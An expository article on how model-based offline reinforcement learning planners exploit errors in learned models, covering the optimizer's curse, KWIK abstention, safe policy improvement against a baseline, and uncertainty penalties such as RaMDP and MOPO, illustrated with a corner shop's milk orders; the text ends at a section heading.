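# Halting, abstaining and reverting to a baseline when a planner's learned model cannot be trusted

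## Why planners go wrong where their learned model has little data

Planning means choosing actions by working out their consequences beforehand. In model-based reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program first uses recorded data to estimate how a system responds to actions. It then searches this estimate, called the learned model, for the course of action with the highest predicted reward. The approach is most appealing where trial and error is slow or dangerous, as in medicine, farming or industrial control. A well-known weakness is that the model is inaccurate where there is little data. The search tends to pick plans that lead into those regions, because an overestimated reward looks the same as a reward that is really high.

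The mildest remedy is to penalize uncertain options. Stricter remedies stop the plan, decline to act, or return to a policy already in use. We need some notation to determine whether the stricter remedies guarantee anything that a penalty alone cannot.

### The Markov decision process

Each evening, the owner of a corner shop counts the crates of milk left in a fridge that holds nine, and orders between zero and ten more for the morning. The number of crates left is the state, s, and the order is the action, a. The next day's profit is the reward, r, and the number of crates left the following evening is the next state, s′. Demand varies, so each state and action has a probability distribution over next states, P(s′ | s, a). The process is a Markov decision process (MDP) because this distribution depends only on the present state and action. A state and an action available in it form a state-action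 pair, and the shop has 10 × 11 = 110 of them.

A policy, π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Always order five" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin between four and five. To compare policies one adds up their rewards over time, giving a reward t days ahead the weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the expected total:

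J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With a daily discount factor of γ = 0.95, a pound earned two weeks from now is worth about 49p today. The planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ), here 20 days. If no reward exceeds R_max in size, no policy's value can exceed R_max/(1 − γ).

### Learning a model by counting

The owner does not know P and has only a ledger of past evenings. In the offline (or "batch") setting, the planner must work from that ledger alone and cannot try an order to see what happens. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) points out that this removes the exploration an online learner would use to correct its model.

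For a small problem the obvious learned model comes from counting. Let N(s, a) be the number of times the pair occurs in the data, and N(s, a, s′) the number of those occasions that led to s′. The estimated probability is the share:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

The estimated reward is the average of the recorded rewards. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) uses the name "Basic RL" for a planner that treats these estimates as correct and looks for the optimal policy under them.

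Suppose the ledger holds only one evening on which the owner had four crates left and ordered ten, and a street party emptied the fridge the next day. The estimate P̂ then assigns probability 1 to an empty fridge. With two evenings at the same stock and order, it can assign each outcome only 0, ½ or 1. A probability of 1 in P̂ can rest on one evening or a thousand, and only the count distinguishes the two cases.

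Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give a bound on the error. Measure the error for a pair by adding up, over all next states, the absolute difference between estimated and true probability, which gives a number between 0 and 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every pair at once is at most

e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · ln( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

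where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the shop, with δ = 0.05, a pair needs eight observations before the bound drops below 2, the largest error possible in any case. Getting it down to 0.2 takes 732. Halving the error always takes four times the data. The true error will usually be a good deal smaller than this, but a proof has to work with the bound.

### Why the highest estimate is probably too high

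A planner chooses actions using its model's estimates, so errors in those estimates influence which actions it chooses. Sparse data therefore does more harm than it would if the errors were unrelated to the planner's choices.

Suppose that, on evenings with four crates left, the owner has ordered five crates 400 times and each of the ten other quantities twice. Suppose too that every quantity brings the same mean profit of £100 the next day, normally distributed with a standard deviation of £20, and that later days can be ignored. The average over 400 evenings will lie within a pound or two of £100. An average over two evenings has a standard deviation of about £14, and the highest of ten such averages will be about £122 on average. A planner that picks the highest estimate will drop the routine order about 999 times in 1,000. The predicted gain from switching is about £22, but the mean profit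 stays the same.

Now suppose the routine order is worth £110 a day and each alternative £100. The planner keeps the routine order only if the averages for all ten alternatives, each based on few trials, fall below roughly £110. This happens about 6 times in 100. The other 94 times, the planner picks an alternative and loses £10 a day. If the owner had tried each alternative 200 times, the planner would almost never make this mistake.

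Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after the paper of that name by Smith and Winkler (2006). In their smallest example, quoted in the EA Forum's entry on the subject, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one, but the highest estimate averages 0.85. The overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* the paper (2007) replaced some faulty simulation figures but did not change this pattern. The effect can occur even when every estimate is unbiased. *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives it from Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, so the expected maximum of several estimates is at least the maximum of their expectations.

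In planning, the corresponding failure is called model exploitation, in which a planner chooses actions because the learned model overrates them. The problem is worse over a sequence of decisions than in the one-evening calculation, because the planner takes a maximum in every state and uses the resulting values to compute the values of earlier states. If the model wrongly predicts a large profit from ordering ten crates when four are left, any action that tends to leave four crates will look good as well.

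Systematic errors in a model, as well as random noise, can make a planner overestimate its results. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the real problem of matching refugees to cities, but set it up so that no policy could beat random assignment. The usual procedure, in which a fitted model both guides the assignment and predicts its results, still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Fitting separate models to choose and evaluate the policy does not reliably prevent this, and neither does high accuracy on held-out data. A model that has the wrong form, or that smooths its estimates where data are sparse, can be nearly right on the historical distribution and badly wrong on the one a new policy produces. The gains of 22–75% in the published matching studies may still be real, but the simulation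 shows that the procedure could have produced such estimates even if they were not.

### How bad planning without safeguards can get

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what can be promised for the plain recipe, which they call Batch: collect data, fit the best model, plan in it, deploy the result. They count costs instead of rewards, so a lower J is better. For the resulting policy π̂ and any rival π′,

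J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + ½ (c_π̂ + c_π′) · H · ε_model

ε_plan is how far π̂ falls short of π′ inside the model, ε_model is the model's average error on the kind of data it was fitted to, and H is a constant that scales as γ/(1 − γ)². The two c's are the important terms. For a given policy, c is the largest ratio, over all pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data.

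The rival's ratio, c_π′, is something one has to live with, since no method can hope to match a policy whose actions the data hardly cover. The planner's own ratio, c_π̂, is what breaks the guarantee. Nobody knows it until the planning is over, and Ross and Bagnell expect it to come out large in practice: where data are few the model may greatly underestimate the cost, which encourages the planner to go there. If the data come from running an existing policy and π̂ takes actions which that policy never takes, the ratio has no upper limit, and π̂ can be "arbitrarily worse" than the policy the owner started with. (Costs lie in a fixed range, so this cannot mean infinitely worse. It means that low training error sets no limit short of the worst the problem allows.)

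Experiments with a simulated helicopter fit the analysis. Batch learned to hover well with only one of three ways of collecting the data. A method that repeatedly flew the new policy, added the results to the data and refitted the model did well with all three. However, this method needs access to the real system, which an offline planner lacks.

Petrik and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They bound the loss from trusting the model by 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest error e(s, a) over all state-action pairs, so one order that the shop has hardly ever tried is enough to make the bound useless. In a small grid problem representing customers of a website, the planner without safeguards could do significantly worse than the existing policy, mostly when it had few samples.

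Even a fairly accurate model does not remove the danger over long horizons. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitability as a relation between two models that rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For finite MDPs, the paper proves that this holds for practically any imperfect model if the planner may choose among all policies, or even just among all nearly optimal ones. The reversal may be tiny, though, and the paper's bound on its size is more useful. The bound assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. It uses d, the model's largest error on any state-action pair, measured in total variation distance, which is half the summed difference used above. If the horizon 1/(1 − γ) is below √(ε/d), the two models cannot rank any two policies in opposite orders with a value gap of more than ε in both models. With d = 0.001 and a horizon of 10 steps, this limits reversals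 to about 0.1, or 1% of the highest possible value. At 100 steps, the limit is about 10, or 10% of the highest possible value.

Short horizons may explain why exploitation sometimes does not appear. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on one simulated task, swinging up a jointed pendulum, and found little difference over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to a short prediction horizon combined with replanning at every step, and does not claim that models for other tasks are as accurate. One task is limited evidence, but the explanation agrees with the horizon result.

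### Known pairs, unknown pairs and the baseline

If the model is unreliable for particular state-action pairs, a planner can try to label them. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) calls a pair known if the total variation distance between the learned and true next-state distributions is guaranteed to be at most some tolerance α, and unknown otherwise. The known pairs form the trusted region, and the rule that labels pairs is the detector. The detector has to label a pair unknown when nobody can show that the model is right about it, even if the model happens to be right.

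The simplest detector is a threshold on the count N(s, a). At α = 0.1, the bound of Petrik and colleagues would require the shop to have those 732 observations of every known pair, which would take at least two years of evenings with the same stock and the same order. Practical detectors require less data. A common one trains several models on the same data and labels a pair unknown where their predictions disagree by more than a set amount. Disagreement takes little computation to measure and is a sign of error, but several models can agree and all be wrong.

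Finally, the baseline policy is the existing policy that a new policy must not perform worse than. For the shop, it is the way the owner orders now. The data usually comes from running the baseline, so the trusted region tends to cover what the baseline does, and the unknown pairs are mostly departures from it.

There are four main responses to an unknown pair:

- Subtract a penalty from its predicted reward, which a large enough reward elsewhere can still outweigh.
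- Send the plan from that pair to an artificial halt state with the worst reward for ever, as Kidambi and colleagues do.
- Revert to the baseline there, as Laroche and colleagues do by copying its action probabilities.
- Refuse to predict or to act, and perhaps ask someone for help.

Another option is to repair the model. *RENEW* (2026) describes pessimism (penalties, or staying close to the data) as the typical response, but instead corrects the learned dynamics using people's preferences between trajectories. This requires new information, whereas the four responses are for a planner that must work with the information it already has.

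### Good enough, or no worse than before?

A guarantee for the new policy can either put a lower bound on its true value or establish that it is at least as good as the baseline. Petrik and colleagues call a policy safe if its true value is guaranteed to be no lower than the baseline's. Laroche and colleagues use a looser version, safe policy improvement, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is no more than a margin ζ worse than the baseline.

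With complete information, the policy with the highest value also has the largest lead over the baseline. *ARMOR* (2022) notes that seeking the highest value and seeking the largest lead can pick out different policies when the data cover only part of the problem. An example from Petrik and colleagues shows why. A system has one well-understood state and one uncertain state, which will turn out to be worth either +10 or −10. The baseline and a new policy both pass through the uncertain state and act identically there. The new policy earns 1 more in the well-understood state, so its total is 11 or −9, against 10 or −10 for the baseline.

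A new policy can beat the baseline by 1 whether an unknown fact turns out well or badly, scoring +11 against +10 in one case and −9 against −10 in the other. A cautious test that compares the new policy's worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, +10, still rejects the new policy. The test fails because it assumes one value of the unknown fact for the new policy and a different value for the baseline. Comparing the policies directly, under the same value, cancels the uncertainty they share.

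What a planner maximises also affects how much tuning it needs. In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a planner that maximises a pessimistic estimate of absolute value improves on the data-collecting policy only for certain settings of a tuning constant. If it instead maximises a pessimistic estimate of how much better it does than that policy, it improves on the policy for every non-negative setting, under the paper's assumptions.

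Someone deciding whether to replace a working system often cares most about how the new policy compares with the current one, and He reports that many methods with theoretical backing stay out of use because they do not beat the policy already in place. But a new policy can pass this comparison and still be bad. If the shop loses money under its present ordering habit, a policy that also loses money can be certified as no worse.

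## Learners that may answer "I don't know"

Penalties, halt states and returns to the baseline all depend on a detector that labels the right state-action pairs unknown. If the detector labels a pair known and the model is wrong there, none of these safeguards is triggered. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the KWIK framework, which sets out what a learner must do for its predictions to deserve trust. A KWIK learner may decline to predict a limited number of times, but every prediction it makes must be right.

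### The protocol

The learner is a program that predicts an output y for each input x. It starts with a hypothesis class H, which is a set of candidate functions from inputs to outputs, and two tolerances: ε, the largest acceptable error, and δ, the largest acceptable chance of failure. The environment picks one function h* from H as the true one and keeps it hidden. The run then repeats these steps:

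1. An input x arrives. The theory assumes that an adversary chooses it, so the guarantee has to hold for the most awkward sequence of inputs possible.
2. The learner predicts a value ŷ or answers ⊥, the symbol for "I don't know".
3. After a prediction, the learner sees nothing. The prediction must lie within ε of the true value h*(x), and a single one that does not makes the whole run a failure.
4. After ⊥, the learner sees the outcome, either exactly or with noise. If y is a coin's chance of heads, for example, it sees one toss.

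The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of ⊥ answers in a run, however long it lasts, must be at most B(ε, δ), which should ideally grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that define H. Either requirement alone would be trivial, since a learner could meet the first by always answering ⊥ and the second by always guessing.

### What certainty costs

The simplest KWIK algorithm is memorisation. If there are finitely many inputs and no noise, the learner stores every outcome it sees and answers ⊥ only the first time an input comes up. The bound on ⊥ answers is |X|, the number of possible inputs.

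Li and colleagues use the example of a bar to show how much an assumption can reduce abstentions. One of the n patrons is an instigator, and a fight breaks out whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who is who. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, so a memorising learner may abstain 1,024 times. The enumeration algorithm lists all 10 × 9 = 90 ways of assigning the two roles, and predicts only when every assignment still on the list implies the same outcome. Suppose everyone except Ana is in the bar. There will be a fight if Ana is the peacemaker and none if she isn't, so the learner answers ⊥. A fight would then leave 9 assignments on the list, and a quiet evening would leave 81. The outcome observed after each ⊥ removes at least one wrong hypothesis, and the true one always stays, so the learner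 abstains at most |H| − 1 = 89 times.

Some detectors label a state-action pair unknown when several learned models disagree about it. Enumeration is the ideal form of this method because the learner checks every hypothesis that still fits the data. If the true hypothesis is among them, agreement proves the prediction correct. An ensemble of five or ten trained models omits nearly all the hypotheses that fit the data, so its members can agree and still be wrong.

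With noise, one observation no longer settles an input. To estimate a coin's chance of heads, the learner answers ⊥ for the first T rounds, watches T tosses, and from then on predicts the share of heads it saw. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, shows that it is enough to take

T = (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

To be within 0.1 of the true chance with 95% confidence, the learner needs 185 tosses. To be within 0.01, it needs 18,445.

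A learner can sometimes manage with few abstentions even when the hypothesis class is infinite. In another of the paper's examples, the learner must give the distance from each input point on a plane to a hidden point. The first outcome places the hidden point on a circle, the second leaves at most two candidates, and a third identifies it, so three abstentions are enough. Even with two candidates left, the learner can answer correctly for any point on the line through the first two inputs, because every point on that line is equally far from both candidates. Noise can greatly increase the number of abstentions. For a linear function of d variables, it raises the paper's bound from d abstentions to roughly d³/ε⁴.

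### PAC and mistake-bound learning

Li and colleagues built KWIK from parts of two older frameworks, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning and mistake-bound learning. A mistake-bound learner has to predict every time.

| | Who chooses the inputs | When the learner sees outcomes | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | A fixed probability distribution | In an initial training period | The error rate on later inputs from the same distribution |
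| Mistake-bound | An adversary | After every mistake | The number of mistakes |
| KWIK | An adversary | After every ⊥ | The number of abstentions, with no mistakes allowed |

A PAC guarantee is too weak for a planner because the new policy shifts the distribution of state-action pairs away from that of the data, as in Ross and Bagnell's analysis. A mistake-bound guarantee still applies after the shift, since it holds for any sequence of inputs. But a mistake-bound learner gives no warning before a mistake, and a planner needs one before it acts.

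Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same bound if it guesses wherever it would have answered ⊥. Going the other way can be extremely expensive. Li and colleagues' example is the class of conjunctions, rules of the form "true if all of these conditions hold". Picture a machine with 20 switches that runs only if certain switches are on, and nobody remembers which. A mistake-bound learner can predict "won't run" whenever it is in doubt. It errs only when the machine runs unexpectedly, and then every switch that was off must be irrelevant. Each mistake rules out at least one switch, so there can be at most 20. (The paper's figure of n + 1 covers the general case, in which some switches may have to be off.)

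A KWIK learner may not make that guess. Suppose all 20 switches matter, and the environment first presents the setting with every switch off, then the settings with one switch on, then those with two, and so on. The machine fails each time. Each failure rules out only the hypothesis that the switches now on are exactly the ones that matter, so the learner has to abstain 1,048,575 times before it can be sure.

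### Explore the unknown or avoid it

KWIK came out of reinforcement learning, where agents had to decide which parts of an unfamiliar environment to explore. The paper opens with a small planning problem in which three routes lead to the same place. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three features, and the planner knows the features but not the weights. The true costs are 12 for the top route, 13 for the middle and 14 for the bottom.

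On its first trip the planner takes the middle route. A standard regression can fit the costs observed on that trip perfectly and still wrongly predict a cost of 14 for the top route. Because of that prediction, the planner takes the middle route for ever and never discovers its error. In mistake-bound learning, by contrast, a wrong prediction leads to a correction.

A KWIK learner uses linear algebra to work out which costs follow from the data. The features of every stretch on the bottom route are linear combinations of features it has already seen, so the data determine that this route costs exactly 14. The top route has two stretches with a feature whose weight the data do not determine, so the learner answers ⊥ ("I don't know") for them. If the planner assumes for now that those stretches are free, the top route looks cheapest and the planner tries it. One trip determines all the weights,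 and the planner takes the best route from then on.

R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) applies the same optimism to a whole MDP. Its detector is a count threshold, so a state-action pair stays unknown until the agent has tried it a set number of times. In the planning model, an unknown pair yields the highest possible reward forever. The agent therefore heads for unknown pairs unless it can get nearly as much reward from known ones. Each visit to an unknown pair either yields the hoped-for reward or gives the agent an observation it lacked. Because the number of ⊥ answers is bounded, so is the number of visits that yield less than hoped, and R-max spends only a polynomial number of steps on policies that are not close to optimal.

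A polynomial bound can still require a lot of data. Li and colleagues treat each transition probability as the bias of a separate coin. For the corner shop that means 1,100 coins, one for each combination of stock, order and next day's stock. With ε = 0.1 and an overall δ of 0.05, each coin needs 535 tosses. One evening supplies a toss for all ten coins that share that day's stock and order. There are 110 such pairs of stock and order, so the worst case is 110 × 535 = 58,850 evenings, or about 161 years. The shop could make good orders without learning every pair that accurately, but the figure gives an idea of how much data the assumption-free version needs.

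A cautious planner can use the same labels in the opposite way, to avoid unknown routes. If none of the weights in the route problem is negative, a driver knows after the first trip that the top route's total weight is between 12 and 16. A driver with a hundred trips ahead should try it, because the risk is 3 extra on one trip and the possible gain is 1 on each of the others. With the same data and the same ⊥, a driver who has only one trip and must keep the total weight to 13 or less should stay on the middle route.

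KWIK doesn't settle which of them is right, because it specifies when to answer ⊥ but not what to do next. Kidambi and colleagues' halt state is essentially the R-max construction with the lowest reward in place of the highest. Laroche and colleagues borrow KWIK's split between known and unknown, but copy the baseline instead of halting. *Reliable prediction*, a web page on AI alignment, describes an approach in between, in which a system that predicts how a person would answer questions withholds the predictions that are likely to be unreliable and uses those questions to gather training data.

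### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The enumeration algorithm needed 89 abstentions where memorisation needed 1,024 because it assumed that the bar had one instigator and one peacemaker. Suppose there is an instigator but no peacemaker. On an evening when all ten patrons are there, all 90 hypotheses predict peace, because each assumes that one of the patrons is a peacemaker. The learner predicts "no fight" without answering ⊥, and a fight breaks out. Under the protocol it sees no outcome after a prediction, so it will make the same mistake every time all ten are there. A memorising learner would have abstained on the first such evening and predicted correctly on the later ones.

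The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that h* lies in H, which learning theorists call realizability. A smaller H means fewer abstentions but a greater risk that it excludes h*. Counting, as in the shop's learned model, is relatively safe in this respect because a table can represent any transition probabilities. It still requires those probabilities to stay the same, and milk sales in January may be a poor guide to sales in July. Most models of large problems must also use data from other states to make predictions about rarely visited ones, which requires considerably stronger assumptions.

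Li and colleagues left the case where h* lies outside H as an open problem. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) addressed it by allowing the class to contain only an approximation to the truth. They proved that a model learner that is efficient in this weaker sense still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm. They also found that learning can be substantially slower than in standard KWIK, and so need more data, even on simple problems. In this setting, a prediction labelled "known" is not, in general, guaranteed to be more accurate than the best hypothesis in the class.

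### Allowing a few mistakes

The learner had to abstain so often on the machine with 20 switches because it was not allowed to make mistakes. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum asked how many fewer abstentions a learner needs if it may be wrong k times (*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, 2010). Their learner sees the outcome after every round, whether it predicted or abstained.

With a class of 10,000 hypotheses, enumeration may need 9,999 abstentions, but a learner that is allowed one mistake needs fewer than 200. For each input, it counts the remaining hypotheses that predict each label. If fewer than 100 are in the minority, it predicts the majority label, and otherwise it answers ⊥. Until it makes a mistake, every ⊥ removes at least 100 hypotheses, so it abstains at most 100 times. A mistake means that the minority was right, which leaves fewer than 100 hypotheses, and enumeration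 then needs fewer than 100 further abstentions.

Sayedi and colleagues noticed that this is a well-known puzzle in disguise, in which someone has two identical eggs and must find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. Adjusting the threshold as hypotheses drop out, as the solution to the puzzle does with floors, brings the bound down to √(2|H|), or about 141. With k mistakes the general bound is

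(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

For three mistakes, this gives 40 abstentions. A learner that always follows the majority never abstains and makes at most 13 mistakes, since each mistake removes at least half of the remaining hypotheses.

For some classes the exchange is even better, including the machine's, because the machine fails if any switch that matters is off. Suppose the switches already sorted do not settle the answer. If exactly one unsorted switch is off, the learner answers ⊥, and the outcome shows whether that switch matters. If two or more are off, it predicts "won't run", and if the machine runs after all, none of those switches matters. Each abstention sorts one switch and each mistake sorts at least two, so there are at most 20 abstentions instead of a million, and at most 10 mistakes. The method is also fast, whereas the general algorithm has to go through the whole list of hypotheses.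 Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison later brought a mixture of KWIK and mistake-bound learning into reinforcement learning with a teacher, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*.

Whether to allow a mistake depends on how much harm it would do. In the example with 10,000 hypotheses, the strict rule is worth keeping only if one mistake does more harm than nearly 10,000 abstentions. A fridge full of unsold milk is not that harmful, but a fatal dose of a drug may well be. People want a planner to stop or hand over in cases like the second.

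The bound also depends on someone trying a setting that the learner predicts won't run. An operator who believes this and leaves the machine off will never find out if the prediction was wrong.

### Working from a fixed dataset

KWIK depends on feedback that offline planning does not provide. Every bound above assumes that the learner observes an outcome after each ⊥, which makes a later ⊥ less likely. A planner with only a ledger observes no new outcomes, so an unknown state-action pair stays unknown no matter how long the planner computes.

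*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes the closest counterpart for fixed data, the Consistent Selective Strategy. It keeps every hypothesis that agrees with all the training examples, predicts where those hypotheses all give the same answer, and abstains elsewhere. If the hypothesis class contains the true hypothesis and the labels have no noise, the strategy never errs. No other rule that is guaranteed never to err can predict on an input where this one abstains.

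If m training examples and all future inputs come independently from the same distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chance of an abstention is at most

(1/m) · ( ln 2 · min(|H|, |X|) + ln(1/δ) )

For the bar, with 1,000 recorded evenings and δ = 0.05, that is about 6.5%. There is no such guarantee for infinite classes. Balsubramani describes a case where the positive examples lie on one arc and the negative examples on another, and a straight line separates them perfectly. After any finite number of examples, enough different lines still fit that the strategy abstains on the next input with probability 1.

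When a planner relies on such a strategy, KWIK's guarantee of accurate predictions still holds, because it does not depend on where the inputs come from. Something similar holds for counting with noisy data, because the error bound of Petrik and colleagues covers every pair at once and so applies whichever pairs the planner chooses. The limit on abstentions, however, does depend on the distribution of inputs. Once the bar's owner starts choosing the guests, the 6.5% figure no longer applies, and a planner that searches for the best-looking option may land on unknown inputs nearly every time.

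If the shop's owner has always ordered five crates, at most 10 of the 110 pairs have any data. R-max would recommend one of the other 100, and if the planner never receives the result, it would recommend the same order the next time it ran. Assuming that unknown pairs are good makes sense for an agent that can try them and correct its model. An offline planner can't make that correction, so its rule for unknown pairs has to be one that the owner can accept indefinitely.

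## Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

An offline planner can make uncertain pairs less attractive by lowering their predicted rewards. The penalised reward is

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where r̂ is the reward in the learned model, u(s, a) is an estimate of how far the model may be wrong about the pair, and λ is the weight given to that uncertainty. The transition probabilities stay the same, so any ordinary planning algorithm can search the model with r̃ in place of r̂.

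Whether this helps depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose that, with four crates left, the shop's routine order brings £100 the next day and an order of ten brings £60, but the model predicts £250 for ten because of the street party. If later days don't matter, a penalty of £100 lowers the prediction to £150, which still makes ten crates look better than the routine. A penalty of £160 is enough to keep the routine, but the penalised figure exceeds the true one until the penalty reaches £190, the full overestimate. A general guarantee needs a penalty at least as large as the overestimate for every pair, because nobody knows beforehand which overestimates will affect the plan.

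### Deriving the penalty from counts

Petrik and colleagues derive such a penalty in their reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP). From each predicted reward they subtract

(γR_max / (1 − γ)) · e(s, a)

where e(s, a) is their count-based bound on the error in the transition probabilities. No policy's value exceeds R_max/(1 − γ) in size, so this factor converts an error in probabilities into the largest error in value that it could cause. As long as the bound e holds, the penalised value of every policy is at most its true value.

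This penalty makes the planner extremely cautious. With γ = 0.95, it equals 19 · R_max · e(s, a). For an order that the shop has recorded 732 times at the same stock level, e is 0.2 and the penalty is nearly four times the largest possible reward. Reducing it to R_max takes about 10,560 observations, or 29 years of evenings. Petrik and colleagues attribute the problem to the factor multiplying e(s, a), which assumes that a state with the highest conceivable value exists and can be reached from every other state. In a shop that can reorder every evening, one day's stock affects future rewards far less than this assumption implies.

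A finer derivation takes account of how much the next state matters. He describes a version of VI-LCB, a planning method for small problems, whose penalty depends mainly on

√( Var(V) / N(s, a) )

where Var(V) is the variance of the next state's value under the learned model. If having four crates left is worth about as much as having none, confusing the two does little harm and the penalty is small. With this penalty, the amount of data needed for a near-optimal policy is of the same order as the least that any method could need.

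Laroche and colleagues simplified RaMDP by subtracting κ/√N(s, a), where the user chooses κ. The penalty still shrinks with the square root of the count, as Petrik and colleagues' does, but the proof holds only if κ is large enough. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) tried a grid of values for κ and chose based on performance. On a benchmark with 50 states and a maximum reward of 1, they chose κ = 0.05, while the original formula would give about 176 at δ = 0.05.

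### The guarantee behind MOPO

Counting fails when states are continuous, such as a robot's joint angles, because the same state almost never occurs twice. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that does not depend on counts. It requires an error estimate u(s, a) that is at least as large as the model's error at every state-action pair.

Let J(π) be a policy's true value, Ĵ(π) its value in the learned model and J̃(π) its value there after penalties. The proof compares the model with reality one transition at a time:

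1. Let W_j be the value of following π in the model for j steps and in the real system from then on. W₀ is the true value J(π), and W_j approaches Ĵ(π) as j grows. W_j and W_{j+1} differ in only one transition. Write G(s, a) for the resulting difference at a pair: the expected true value of the next state under the model, minus the same expectation in reality. Adding up all the differences gives

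   Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ · E[G(s₀, a₀) + γG(s₁, a₁) + γ²G(s₂, a₂) + …]

   where the pairs come from running π in the model. The planner can therefore charge for errors along its own imagined path.

2. G depends on true values, which the planner does not have. But their size is limited, so |G(s, a)| is at most R_max/(1 − γ) times d(s, a), the summed difference between the learned and true next-state probabilities.

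3. If u(s, a) ≥ d(s, a) at every pair and λ = γR_max/(1 − γ), the penalty λu(s, a) is at least γ|G(s, a)| everywhere. It follows that J̃(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy.

4. The planner picks the policy π̂ with the highest penalised value, so J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) for any rival π. Let U(π) be the discounted total of u along the rival's path in the model. The model may undervalue the rival by up to λU(π), and the penalty removes another λU(π). Therefore

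   J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π)

With e as the error estimate, this is the same penalty as in RaMDP. (Yu and colleagues call d the total variation distance, which by the usual definition is half as large. Someone who measures error that way should double the penalty if rewards can run from −R_max to R_max.)

So a penalty can provide a guarantee without halting or refusal. Unlike Ross and Bagnell's bound for plain planning, this bound includes only the rival's uncertainty, because the penalty has already lowered the planner's score for uncertainty along its own path.

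Yu and colleagues point out that the guarantee also permits a policy to take a few uncertain actions and then return to familiar states, if the predicted reward outweighs the penalty. When the penalty is large enough, the plan's penalised score is a lower bound on its true return, so a high score is justified. The planner can still exploit the model just as before if the penalty is too small.

If the rival is the baseline, Yu and colleagues expect U to be small, because the data come from running the baseline. That is reasonable, but U must be small enough to offset a large λ. Suppose the shop has 732 observations of every pair that the baseline uses. With the count-based bound as u, the allowance 2λU is 152 · R_max, although no two policies can differ by more than 40 · R_max. The inequality therefore holds whether or not the new policy beats the old one. Petrik and colleagues add a separate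 safeguard, keeping the baseline unless the new policy's penalised value exceeds the baseline's highest possible value.

### From the proof to the program

The program that Yu and colleagues tested does not meet the premise of their theorem. It trains several neural networks on the recorded data. Each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward, and the program uses the largest predicted standard deviation as u. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" and leave λ to the user. They advise a larger λ where u understates the error and a smaller one where u overstates it, but the user may not be able to tell which is the case from recorded data alone.

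A predicted standard deviation also reflects how random the outcome is. If sales vary widely after a certain order, the networks should predict a large spread even after a thousand evenings of data, and the planner will keep penalising that order even though its effects are well known. The networks can also all predict a narrow spread around the wrong value, which makes the penalty too small.

Even so, the penalty helped in most of the experiments. MOPO beat the same algorithm without a penalty on 11 of 12 sets of recordings from simulated walking and running robots. From recordings of a cheetah-like robot trained to run, it also learned a new task, jumping while running. It scored 4,017 on that task, against 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded trial. From recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead, it learned to run at an angle of 30 or 45 degrees, but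 not 60 or 90.

MOPO did badly on the twelfth dataset, half of which came from a fully trained hopping robot. On a scale where an expert scores 100, MOPO scored 24 and the version without a penalty 56, while simply imitating the recorded actions scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports more generally that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance present in the data, although good uncertainty estimates and a well-tuned λ should produce only safe improvements.

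In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) raised the score on that set to 106 with the same kind of penalty. They used a λ of 39, whereas Yu and colleagues had tried only 1 and 5. They also used more networks and much longer imagined runs, so the larger λ may not explain the whole improvement. The best λ varied widely across the 12 sets. Even among the six where the search chose the ensemble's standard deviation as the penalty, it ranged from 0.99 to 37.

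Lu and colleagues also measured how well the penalties track real errors. They trained policies without any penalty, picked those whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed the imagined actions in the true simulator. A penalty is most needed on such runs, where the policy exploits the model's errors. For the cheetah robot, the rank correlation between MOPO's penalty and the actual error was 0.78 on ordinary recordings from other policies but 0.58 on these runs. For the hopping robot, it barely changed (0.71 and 0.73).

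A high correlation would not be enough for the proof anyway, because the proof assumes that u is at least as large as the error at every pair. The correlation can be high even if u falls far short of the error at a few pairs, and the planner can then exploit those pairs.

### DUIPI and actions with no data

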